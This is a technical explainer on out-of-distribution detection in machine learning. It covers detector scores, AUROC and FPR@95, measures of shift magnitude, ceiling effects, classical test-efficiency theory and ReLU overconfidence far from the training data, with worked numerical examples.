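# Out-of-distribution detection across shift sizes: how detector performance changes and how to compare detectors fairly

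## What an OOD detector does and what shift magnitude means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. A detector also checks whether the input resembles the training data enough for the classifier's answer to be meaningful.

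Suppose a park service trains a classifier on photographs of twenty animals, including the domestic dog but not the wolf. In use, the camera records a wolf, a delivery van and, because of a sensor fault, a frame of random noise. No label is right for any of these images. The classifier will very likely call the wolf a dog, perhaps with high confidence, because most of what distinguishes dogs from the other nineteen animals also applies to wolves. The van has less in common with the training photographs, and the noise has nothing recognisable in common with them. The wolf is often the hardest of the three to detect as out-of-distribution and the noise the easiest, but this depends on the detector and on what "further from the training data" means.

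### Scores, thresholds and two measures of performance

A detector gives every input a numerical score. Here, a higher score means a more anomalous input. An operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags any input whose score reaches it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames this as a hypothesis test on a single sample, where the null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution and the score is the test statistic.

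To grade a detector, researchers run it on a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs and measure how well the scores separate the two. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Suppose four ID photographs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD photographs score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The OOD photographs with scores of 4 and 5 each score higher than three ID photographs, and those with scores of 7 and 8 each score higher than all four. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14 of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't require a threshold.

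FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. If OOD inputs are the positives, it is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. With only four OOD photographs, the detector must catch all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 4. The detector then also flags the ID photograph that scored 6, so FPR@95 is 1/4, or 25%.

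Papers differ on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of a large benchmark suite, treats ID inputs as positive, while its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD inputs as positive. Switching the positive class leaves the AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score is also flipped, but it can change FPR@95. With ID as the positive class, the detector must accept 95% of the ID photographs, here all four, which puts the threshold just above 6. The detector then also accepts the OOD photographs with scores of 4 and 5, so its FPR@95 on the same eight photographs is now 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* also describes the metric as the false-positive rate at a 95% true-negative rate, which read literally is always 5%. The direction of the score varies between papers too. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), a high score marks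 an input as ID.

Both measures describe a detector on one particular pair of datasets. If vans replace the wolves, the same detector has a different AUROC.

### The main families of detector

Several detectors use the classifier's output. A neural classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one. The softmax-confidence detector, which Yang and colleagues call the most basic baseline, treats an input as anomalous when the largest probability is low. The maximum-logit detector uses the largest logit instead. The energy score is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so every class contributes to it, though the largest logits dominate.

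The difference matters because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, −4 and −5, since the second set is the first minus 6. Softmax confidence is therefore the same for both inputs, but their maximum logits and energy scores each differ by 6.

Distance-based detectors use features, the internal numbers that a network computes before its output. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre, scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to a nearby training example, usually the k-th closest, and needs no assumption about the shape of the classes.

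Other families of detectors don't need a classifier. A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution and gives improbable inputs a high score. A reconstruction model learns to compress and rebuild training data, and its score is the error in rebuilding a new input. An isolation forest builds many random trees, each of which splits the data at random values of random features, and gives a high score to inputs that are isolated after few splits.

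### Four meanings of magnitude

When researchers call one shift larger than another, they may have any of four quantities in mind.

The first is a physical or simulated setting, such as how many degrees a camera has turned or how much noise a program adds to an image. CIFAR-10C, a set of artificially degraded copies of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, has 19 types of corruption with five severity levels each. Settings are easy to control and reproduce, but they are comparable only within the same type of change, since level 3 blur may not be equal to level 3 fog.

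Another measure of shift magnitude is a distance between two distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Fréchet distance compares the distributions' means and covariances, often in the feature space of a network such as CLIP, a model of images and text.

Shift magnitude can also be measured for a single sample, as its distance from the training data. This is closer to what a detector computes, but it can differ from the distance between distributions because an ordinary dataset contains a few unusual samples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes OOD detection from anomaly detection, noting that an input in a low-density region does not necessarily mean the distribution has shifted.

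The last is harm, the amount by which the model's predictions get worse.

A one-dimensional example shows how these measures can disagree. A model receives a single number, which in training has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and predicts "positive" whenever the number is above zero. The true class depends on the number plus unseen noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the model errs on about 15% of inputs, mostly near zero. If the mean moves to 3, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 3 and a typical input lies far from the training mean, but the error rate drops below 1% because few inputs remain near the boundary. If instead the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the Wasserstein-1 distance is only about 0.72 and a typical input lies closer to the training mean than the training data do, yet the error rate rises to about 44%. The first shift is larger by distribution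 distance and sample distance, but the second does more harm. Their settings have no common scale because one changes the mean and the other changes the standard deviation.

The same happens with real data. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) measured three shifts within LargeST-SD, a dataset of traffic counts. They also measured the change in forecasting error for two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which they used without further training.

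| Shift | Wasserstein-1 distance (vehicles per 15 min) | Error change, Chronos-2 | Error change, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| Most sensors to a held-out group | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak hours | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

The smallest shift by distance harms forecasting, while the largest makes it easier. This is partly because both models rescale their input by its own recent mean and spread before forecasting. Adding a constant b to a whole series, past and future, therefore moves the forecast by b and leaves the error unchanged. The Wasserstein-1 distance, however, equals the size of b and can grow without limit. When Bishi and colleagues added 1,000 to real data, the error of Chronos-2 changed by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic.

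Across all nine shifts in three traffic datasets, the rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.47 (p = 0.20), which is too weak to establish an inverse relation. The held-out-sensor result changes sign under other ways of choosing the sensors. Harm also depends on how it is measured. Off-peak traffic is light, so a smaller absolute error can be a larger relative one, and on a percentage measure the off-peak error of Chronos-2 rose by 63%. Still, the weekend case alone is a counterexample to the assumption that more distance means more harm.

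Shifts of nearly equal distance from the training data can reduce an image classifier's accuracy by very different amounts. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) used the corrupted images of CIFAR-10C to test a network trained on CIFAR-10. Two of the corrupted sets had nearly the same Fréchet distance from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other.

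In other studies, distance from the training data closely tracks loss of accuracy. In *Control+Shift* (2024), which uses generated images, the loss grows roughly linearly with nearest-neighbour distance from the training set, and more slowly for models whose training included altered copies of the images. *TabMF* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.933 between a learned distance and the published loss of accuracy, though over only nine tabular tasks. Distance can therefore be a good guide to harm, but the relationship needs to be checked for each model and dataset.

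How far a shift moves inputs from the training data can differ from how much it harms predictions, and this affects what counts as a good detector. AUROC measures how well a detector separates shifted inputs from the training data, regardless of the effect on predictions. A detector that reliably flagged off-peak traffic would therefore have a high AUROC, even though its alarms would be unnecessary when judged by absolute error. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which covers pretrained models for tabular data, frames the problem as one of sign, because a distance between distributions is never negative, while accuracy can rise or fall. It proposes adding a second signal that estimates the change in accuracy directly.

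### Direction, type and "support"

Two shifts of equal magnitude can differ in direction. For example, two features that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 usually rise and fall together. If an input is shifted 2 units from the mean so that both features rise equally, its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If it is shifted 2 units so that one feature rises and the other falls by the same amount, the distance is about 6.3. A detector that ignores the correlation would treat these inputs alike. A curve of detection performance against shift magnitude therefore applies to the direction in which the data was shifted, and may look different for another direction.

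Shifts also differ in type. A semantic shift changes what an image depicts, as when a classifier with no wolf class receives a photograph of a wolf. A covariate shift changes the appearance of the image but not its class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two types as separate axes. It defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation of class to input, P(C|X), stays fixed. In a semantic shift, P(C|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. This definition of semantic shift is idealised, since photographs of a new species also change P(X). A photograph of a wolf at night combines both types of shift, and each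 can be mild or severe.

The type of shift determines whether a detector should flag an input. *COOkeD* (2025) states the common convention, in which the aim is to find semantic shift and an input with only a covariate shift still counts as ID, so flagging a photo of a dog at night is a false alarm. On ImageNet-1K, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues found that the AUROC of softmax confidence against closely related new classes fell from 0.760 to 0.608 when the ID set also included corrupted images, restyled images and newly collected images of the same classes. A detector that responds strongly to any change scores well when covariate-shifted inputs count as OOD, but poorly when they count as ID.

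Writers often describe OOD data as lying outside the "support" of the training distribution. In mathematics, the support is roughly the region where the density is above zero. For a normal distribution that is the entire line, so even an extremely improbable value, 40 standard deviations from the mean, is inside the support. In practice, people mean the region where training data occur with non-negligible density, which requires choosing a cut-off. About one draw in 16,000 from a normal distribution falls more than four standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off at four would rarely exclude any points from a small training set but would exclude dozens from a set of a million. Usage can be looser still. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes images of classes that the model never saw as coming "from the same support" because they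 belong to the same dataset.

### Near and far in OpenOOD

Image benchmarks mostly divide shifts by magnitude into two groups, near-OOD and far-OOD. In the first OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD datasets as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD datasets as also having an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. The two groups therefore differ in the type of shift as well as its size, and either could explain a difference in results between them.

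For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the OOD datasets by how difficult detection had proved in experiments, because they found it hard to say which new classes are semantically close to a thousand diverse ones. They labeled the hard group near-OOD and the easy group far-OOD. This is a reasonable way to build a demanding test, but it makes "near-OOD is harder" partly true by construction. The grouping also changed between versions. iNaturalist (photographs of plants) and OpenImage-O are far-OOD in version 1.5, but the first version listed them separately from its far-OOD sets.

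Other fields and papers define near and far differently. In the medical-imaging work above, near means unseen classes from the same dataset and far means another kind of scan. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorts datasets into three groups by measured distance. Whether a dataset is near or far also depends on the training data. In that paper, images of house numbers fall in the middle group relative to CIFAR-10 but in the far group relative to Tiny ImageNet.

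Far-OOD data can be harder to detect than near-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues sorted OOD data into near and far groups by content rather than difficulty. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group.

Even this coarse division can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet-1K, softmax confidence scores higher than the nearest-neighbour detector on near-OOD data (0.760 against 0.711) but lower on far-OOD data (0.852 against 0.902). Yet Zhang and colleagues also observed that, across methods, near-OOD and far-OOD performance tend to rise together, which would favour using one good detector everywhere. Finding out whether the better detector at one magnitude stays better at others requires measurements at many magnitudes. Two groups are not enough, because they differ in type as well as distance and because gaps between detectors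 shrink anyway as scores approach the maximum.

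## Why differences between detectors shrink: the statistical argument

If two detectors both have an AUROC of at least 1 − ε, their AUROCs differ by at most ε, because neither can exceed 1. For example, two detectors that both reach at least 0.99 are within 0.01 of each other, however differently they work. This shrinking of differences as detectors approach a metric's maximum is called the ceiling effect. The bound requires no assumptions about the data, but it guarantees a small difference only when both AUROCs are close to 1. Some detectors never get that close because their scores stop rising with distance from the training data, so a gap can persist at any shift size.

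The bound doesn't describe the gap between detectors at smaller shifts, or show whether detectors with nearly equal AUROCs perform nearly equally well in use. A simple model helps with both questions.

### Two detectors in a Gaussian model

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 on ID inputs and kδ on OOD inputs. Here δ is the shift magnitude, and k is the detector's efficiency, meaning how far its mean score moves per unit of shift.

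Detectors can easily differ in k. Suppose an input has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift raises the mean of the first by δ. A detector that uses the first feature as its score has k = 1. A detector that adds the two features and divides by √2, to keep the standard deviation at 1, has k = 1/√2, or about 0.7, because the second feature contributes noise but no signal.

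The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The difference between their scores is normal with mean kδ and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(kδ/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs above the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. That threshold is kδ − 1.645, so FPR@95 is Φ(1.645 − kδ). FPR@95 is the same whichever class counts as positive, because the two standard deviations are equal.

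| Shift δ | AUROC, k = 1 | AUROC, k = 0.7 | Gap | Ratio of the two values of 1 − AUROC | FPR@95, k = 1 | FPR@95, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.598 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.690 | 0.07 | 1.3 | 74.1% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.839 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 36.1% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.931 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 8.8% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.9% | 12.4% |
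| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 135 | 0.0007% | 0.5% |

The difference in AUROC at a given shift is the vertical gap between the two performance curves. With no shift, both detectors perform at chance, so the gap is zero. It grows to a maximum of about 0.085 near δ = 1.7 and then shrinks. A benchmark with only very small or very large shifts would make these detectors look alike.

The horizontal gap compares the shifts at which the detectors reach the same performance. To reach an AUROC of 0.95, the stronger detector needs a shift of 2.33 and the weaker one a shift of 3.32. The weaker detector needs a shift 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as large at every level of performance, because both AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on the product kδ.

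In relative errors, the weaker detector falls further behind as the shift grows. Its 1 − AUROC, the chance that it ranks a pair in the wrong order, is 1.3 times the stronger detector's at δ = 1, 10 times at δ = 4 and 135 times at δ = 6. Whether this ratio matters depends on how rare the mistakes are, and at δ = 6 both detectors are probably good enough for most uses.

At δ = 4, the two detectors' AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.976 look close, but their FPR@95 values still differ by 11.5 percentage points. The stronger detector wrongly flags about 93 of every 10,000 ID inputs, and the weaker one about 1,240. FPR@95 also has a best possible value, zero, but in this model the detectors converge on it at larger shifts than they need to converge on an AUROC of 1.

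Reversing the formula gives a = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where a is the distance between the two score means in standard deviations. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses this relation to simulate data with a chosen AUROC. For the detectors above, a equals kδ, which is 4 and 2.8 at δ = 4, then 6 and 4.2 at δ = 6, so on this scale the difference grows with the shift. When AUROC is close to 1, however, a depends on a few misordered pairs, and it is infinite if the test set is perfectly separated.

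### The best possible detector at each shift

A low AUROC may mean that the detector is weak, or that the data overlap so much that no detector could separate them. Neyman and Pearson (1933) gave a way to tell these apart in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They proved that when an observation can come from only two distributions, a test that compares how probable it is under each misses the fewest true cases of all tests with the same false-alarm rate.

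For OOD detection, the corresponding score is the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), the density of the input x under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the result to detection benchmarks. The ratio gives the highest true-positive rate at every false-positive rate, so no other score can have a higher AUROC.

In the two-feature example, the second feature has the same distribution in both sets, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio, leaving exp(δx − δ²/2), where x is the first feature. This rises with x for every positive δ, so the detector with k = 1 is the best possible at every shift in this direction. At δ = 0.5 its AUROC is 0.638, and no detector could do better, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions. If both detectors do at least as well as chance, the vertical gap between them at δ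 = 0.5 can't exceed 0.138. The overlap between the two distributions therefore limits the gap at small shifts, while the maximum AUROC of 1 limits it at large shifts.

Total variation distance measures this overlap without reference to a detector. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. No detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than this distance. Between N(0, 1) and N(δ, 1), the distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, which is 0.38 at δ = 1 and 0.95 at δ = 4. At δ = 1, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can therefore catch at most 43% of OOD inputs, and the likelihood-ratio detector catches 26%.

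If TV denotes this distance, the best achievable AUROC lies between 1/2 + TV/2 and 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the upper expression as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but in general it is only an upper bound. At δ = 1, the bounds are 0.69 and 0.81, and the best achievable AUROC is 0.76. The upper bound is exact in special cases, such as two uniform distributions of equal width with one shifted from the other.

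No score has a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio, so *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses the AUROC of any score, with an allowance for sampling error, as a lower bound on how separable two distributions are. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, the best achievable AUROC is at least 0.90, but an AUROC of 0.60 doesn't show that the distributions are hard to separate, because another detector might do much better.

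Practitioners usually cannot compute the likelihood ratio because it depends on p_out, the density of data they have not yet seen. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) makes this point and describes methods that use a proxy for p_out. Even a detector that only flags inputs with low training density has an implicit proxy, since it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio with a constant p_out. Any choice of proxy favours some shifts over others.

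### Power functions and why no test is best everywhere

The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is something to detect. A power function gives this probability for every possible shift at a fixed false-alarm rate. In the equal-variance Gaussian model, the power at a false-alarm rate of 5% is Φ(kδ − 1.645), which equals 1 − FPR@95. A curve of FPR@95 against shift magnitude is therefore one minus the power function.

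For example, two detectors might check a single number that follows N(0, 1) in training. One flags values above 1.645, and the other flags values above 1.96 or below -1.96. Both have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Shift in the mean | Power, flags high values only | Power, flags both extremes |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.01% | 52% |
| +1 | 26% | 17% |
| +2 | 64% | 52% |
| +3 | 91% | 85% |

The detector that flags only high values is better at every upward shift and nearly useless for downward ones. Neyman and Pearson concluded that no single test is best if the mean may move either way. The problem is even harder when the standard deviation may change too. The best rule then flags samples inside or outside a circle on a plot of sample mean against sample standard deviation, and the circle's centre depends on the particular change.

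The best test against a given alternative ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, which depends on the alternative. A single test can be best against every alternative in a family only if their likelihood ratios all rank inputs in the same order. Upward shifts in the mean of a normal distribution meet this condition, but there is no reason to expect a realistic collection of OOD data, with new classes, blur and sensor faults, to meet it.

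In another example from Neyman and Pearson, one test is best for every size of increase, and the ceiling effect still appears. They tested whether a standard deviation had increased, using five observations from a normal distribution with a known mean and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best test uses the average squared deviation from the known mean, while the sample variance uses deviations from the sample's own mean and so loses a little information. When the standard deviation doubles, the sample variance misses the change 49% of the time and the best test 42%. When it triples, the sample variance misses 17%, and the same calculation gives 11% for the best test. When it is five times as large, the figures are 3.0% and 1.2%. The difference falls from 7 points to less than 2, while the ratio of misses rises from about 1.2 to 2.4.

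### Efficiency at small shifts and at fixed shifts

Statisticians often compare tests by how many observations each test needs. *Asymptotic relative efficiency in testing* (Nikitin, 2010) defines the relative efficiency of test T with respect to test V as the number of observations V needs divided by the number T needs to reach the same power at the same false-alarm rate against the same shift. An efficiency of 0.5 means that T needs twice as many observations as V.

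The horizontal gap between two detectors is related to how many inputs each one needs. If a detector averages the scores of n inputs from the same source, the noise in the average falls by a factor of √n. The detector with k = 0.7 therefore needs about 2.04 times as many inputs (1/0.7²) to match the detector with k = 1. In the Gaussian model, the ratio of sample sizes is the square of the ratio of shifts.

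For most tests, relative efficiency varies with the false-alarm rate, the required power and the shift. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Efficiency, asymptotic* describes it as complete but inconvenient, because an explicit formula for this dependence is rarely available. Statisticians therefore take one of the three quantities to a limit, and their choice determines which shifts the comparison applies to.

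In *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, lecture notes from the late 1940s, Pitman let the shift shrink to zero in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, so that power settles at a value between the false-alarm rate and 1. Breheny explains in his lecture notes that if the shift stays fixed, the power of any reasonable test goes to 1 as n grows, which leaves nothing to compare.

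Pitman applied this to the sign test, which tests whether the median is zero by counting positive observations and ignoring their sizes. With normal data and a mean of m/√n standard deviations, the power of the standard t test approaches Φ(m − λ) and that of the sign test approaches Φ(0.80m − λ), where λ is the threshold that fixes the false-alarm rate. These are the curves of the Gaussian model with k = 1 and k = 0.80. The squared ratio of the two k values is 2/π, or 0.64, so the sign test needs about 1.57 times as many observations to match the t test's power. *On a Theorem of Pitman* (Noether, 1955) later extended the underlying theorem.

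*Stochastic comparison of tests* (Bahadur, 1960) takes a different limit, holding the shift and the power fixed while the permitted false-alarm rate goes to zero. It measures how quickly evidence against "no shift" accumulates by the rate at which the p-value falls as observations arrive. *An Optimal Property of the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (Bahadur, 1967) proves that, for each alternative, this rate cannot exceed a bound set by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the shift is real. Under stricter conditions, the likelihood-ratio test attains this bound.

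Nikitin gives a case where Pitman's and Bahadur's measures of efficiency disagree. The data are normal with a known variance of 1, and the question is whether the mean θ is above zero. One test uses the sample mean, and the other is the t test, which estimates the variance even though it is known. The tests are equivalent by Pitman's measure, but the t test is less efficient by Bahadur's at every positive θ.

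The p-value falls at a rate proportional to θ² for the sample mean, ln(1 + θ²) for the t test, and 2[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] for the sign test, where p = Φ(θ) is the probability of a positive observation. Dividing each expression by θ² gives that test's Bahadur efficiency relative to the sample mean.

| True mean θ | t test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|
| Limit as θ approaches 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
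| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The top row agrees with Pitman's measure. *A Condition Under Which the Pitman and Bahadur Approaches to Efficiency Coincide* (Wieand, 1976) establishes when an approximate form of Bahadur's measure has the same limit as Pitman's, and *On Local and Nonlocal Measures of Efficiency* (1987) proves a similar equivalence for a class of tests based on ranks. At larger shifts the sign test falls behind because it can't distinguish an observation of 2 from one of 5, and a single efficiency figure calculated for shifts near zero doesn't reflect this loss.

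Bahadur's measure can also hide differences between tests. Bahadur notes that, for a normal mean, a test for changes in either direction eventually has a p-value exactly twice that of a test for increases only, yet both attain the optimal rate because a factor of 2 is negligible beside exponential decay. The detectors in the power table above differ in this way, and their power differed considerably at a 5% false-alarm rate. Nikitin reports that Pitman's measure has been the better guide at moderate sample sizes.

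Simulation can avoid both limits. In *Empirical interpretation of the Pitman efficiency*, Inglot (2026) compared two tests of whether data are uniform between 0 and 1, one based on the mean of the observations and the other on the mean of their squares, at a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of about 50%. Inglot moved the data gradually from the uniform distribution towards a humped one, along a path for which Pitman's formula gives the squares test an efficiency of 0.417 relative to the mean test. Close to uniform, the squares test needed 4,375 observations and the mean test 1,750, an efficiency of 0.40, which is close to the formula's value. At the far end of the path they needed 490 and 50, an efficiency of 0.10, which is about a quarter of the formula's value.

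On another path, the squares test was the worse test near the uniform distribution, with an efficiency of 0.96, but the better one further along, with an efficiency of 1.37. Distance was not the only thing that varied, because Inglot also mixed uniform data into most of these samples, in varying proportions, to keep the power near 50%. But the mixing probably doesn't explain the reversal. When Inglot fixed the contaminating distribution and mixed it with uniform data, the simulated efficiency stayed close to Pitman's value for that mixture, even when the contaminating share was large.

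That result suggests that a ranking of OOD detectors found when a small share of inputs comes from a new source may well hold when the share is large. There is less reason to expect this when the shift grows because the source itself moves further from the training data.

### When performance curves cross

In the equal-variance model, the detector with the larger k is better at every shift, so the performance curves can't cross. This follows from assuming that OOD scores are as spread out as ID scores and that the average score rises in proportion to δ.

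Suppose first that the OOD scores have a standard deviation of σ. The AUROC becomes Φ(kδ/√(1 + σ²)), a standard result that *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives in an equivalent form. If σ is constant, the greater spread acts like a lower k, and two AUROC curves still don't cross. FPR@95 behaves differently. Let detector A have k = 1 and σ = 1, and let detector B have k = 1.5 and σ = 2. (B's spread can't stay at 2 all the way down to δ = 0, where OOD and ID scores must coincide, so the example applies only to larger shifts.)

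| | A, δ = 2 | B, δ = 2 | A, δ = 4 | B, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| FPR@95, OOD as positive | 36.1% | 61.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| FPR@95, ID as positive | 36.1% | 24.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

A has a slightly better AUROC at both shifts. With OOD inputs as the positive class, A has the better FPR@95 at δ = 2 and B has the better one at δ = 4. The ranking is reversed at both shifts with ID inputs as the positive class, the convention in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Under both conventions, the detectors' FPR@95 curves cross at δ = 3.29. Which detector has the better FPR@95 therefore depends on the choice of positive class, which made no difference in the original model.

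*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) warns that a test with the larger AUROC can have less power at all low false-alarm rates. Detectors A and B illustrate this. At δ = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches 37% of OOD inputs and B catches 63%, although A has the higher AUROC.

AUROC curves can cross when the response to δ is not linear. For example, inputs might have 100 independent features, each N(0, 1) in training, and a shift might move the mean a distance δ in some direction. A directional detector measures how far an input lies along one chosen line. If the cosine of the angle between that line and the true shift is 0.3, its scores follow the original model with k = 0.3. A distance detector uses the squared distance from the training mean, which responds equally to shifts in every direction.

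On ID data, the squared distance has mean 100 and variance 200. The shift raises the mean by δ² and the variance by 4δ². With 100 features, the difference between an OOD and an ID score is close to normal, so the AUROC is approximately Φ(δ²/√(400 + 4δ²)). At small shifts, δ² is tiny, so the distance detector barely responds. At large shifts, δ² grows faster than the directional detector's linear response, even though the variance also increases.

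| Shift δ | AUROC, directional detector | AUROC, distance detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The curves cross near δ = 4.7, where both detectors have an AUROC of about 0.84, well below the ceiling. Pitman's measure would give the distance detector an efficiency of zero relative to the directional one, because the distance detector's average score has no slope at δ = 0. Relying on that figure would mean choosing the directional detector even for shifts above 4.7, where it is worse. Testing only at δ = 8 would mean choosing the distance detector, which is worse for every shift below 4.7.

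A detector aligned with the true direction of the shift would outperform both detectors, with k = 1 and an AUROC of 0.998 at δ = 4, but building it requires knowing that direction in advance. If every direction is equally likely, the likelihood ratio depends only on distance from the mean, and the distance detector is the best choice at every δ. The directional detector does better at small shifts because its guess about the direction is partly correct. If the shift were at right angles to its chosen line, its AUROC would stay at 0.5 at any shift size.

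## How scores behave far from the training data

Many common detector scores level off or fall as inputs move away from the training data. In the previous section's Gaussian model, by contrast, a detector's average score rises in proportion to the shift.

If the scores of distant inputs level off at a single value, the AUROC approaches the share of ID inputs that score below that value, with ties counted as half. A score that levels off at the median ID score therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 however far the inputs move, and one that levels off below every ID score has an AUROC of 0. If the score instead grows without limit, it eventually exceeds almost every ID score, and the AUROC approaches 1.

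### Softmax confidence in ReLU networks

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, each logit is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, so the network is an affine function. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and applies one affine function in each.

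*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this structure to work out what happens when an input x moves straight out from the origin to αx, with α growing. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There are finitely many regions, so a path that kept changing region would have to leave one and later return to it. This is impossible because each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

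In the final region, the logit for class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights for that class and a_k is a constant. The gap between two logits changes linearly with α, so the softmax probability of the class with the largest v_k·x tends to 1 as α grows.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. It then holds for almost every x, and the exceptions are inputs for which the leading classes tie. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very mild because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it, and a violation affects only the region where it occurs.

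For example, suppose an input is already in its final region at α = 1, and the logits in that region are α − 2 for class A and 0.5α + 1.5 for class B.

| α | Logit A | Logit B | Highest probability | Anomaly score (1 − highest probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.953 (B) | 0.047 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 11 | 8 | 0.953 (A) | 0.047 |
| 20 | 18 | 11.5 | 0.9985 (A) | 0.0015 |
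| 40 | 38 | 21.5 | 0.9999999 (A) | 0.00000007 |

If the classifier's confidence on ID inputs ranges from 0.90 to 0.99, their anomaly scores range from 0.01 to 0.10. At α = 7, OOD inputs that follow this path score higher than every ID input, so the AUROC is 1. At α = 20, they score lower than every ID input, so the AUROC is 0. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as more normal than ID inputs. Reversing the sign of the score would correct the ranking at α = 20 but make it wrong at α = 7.

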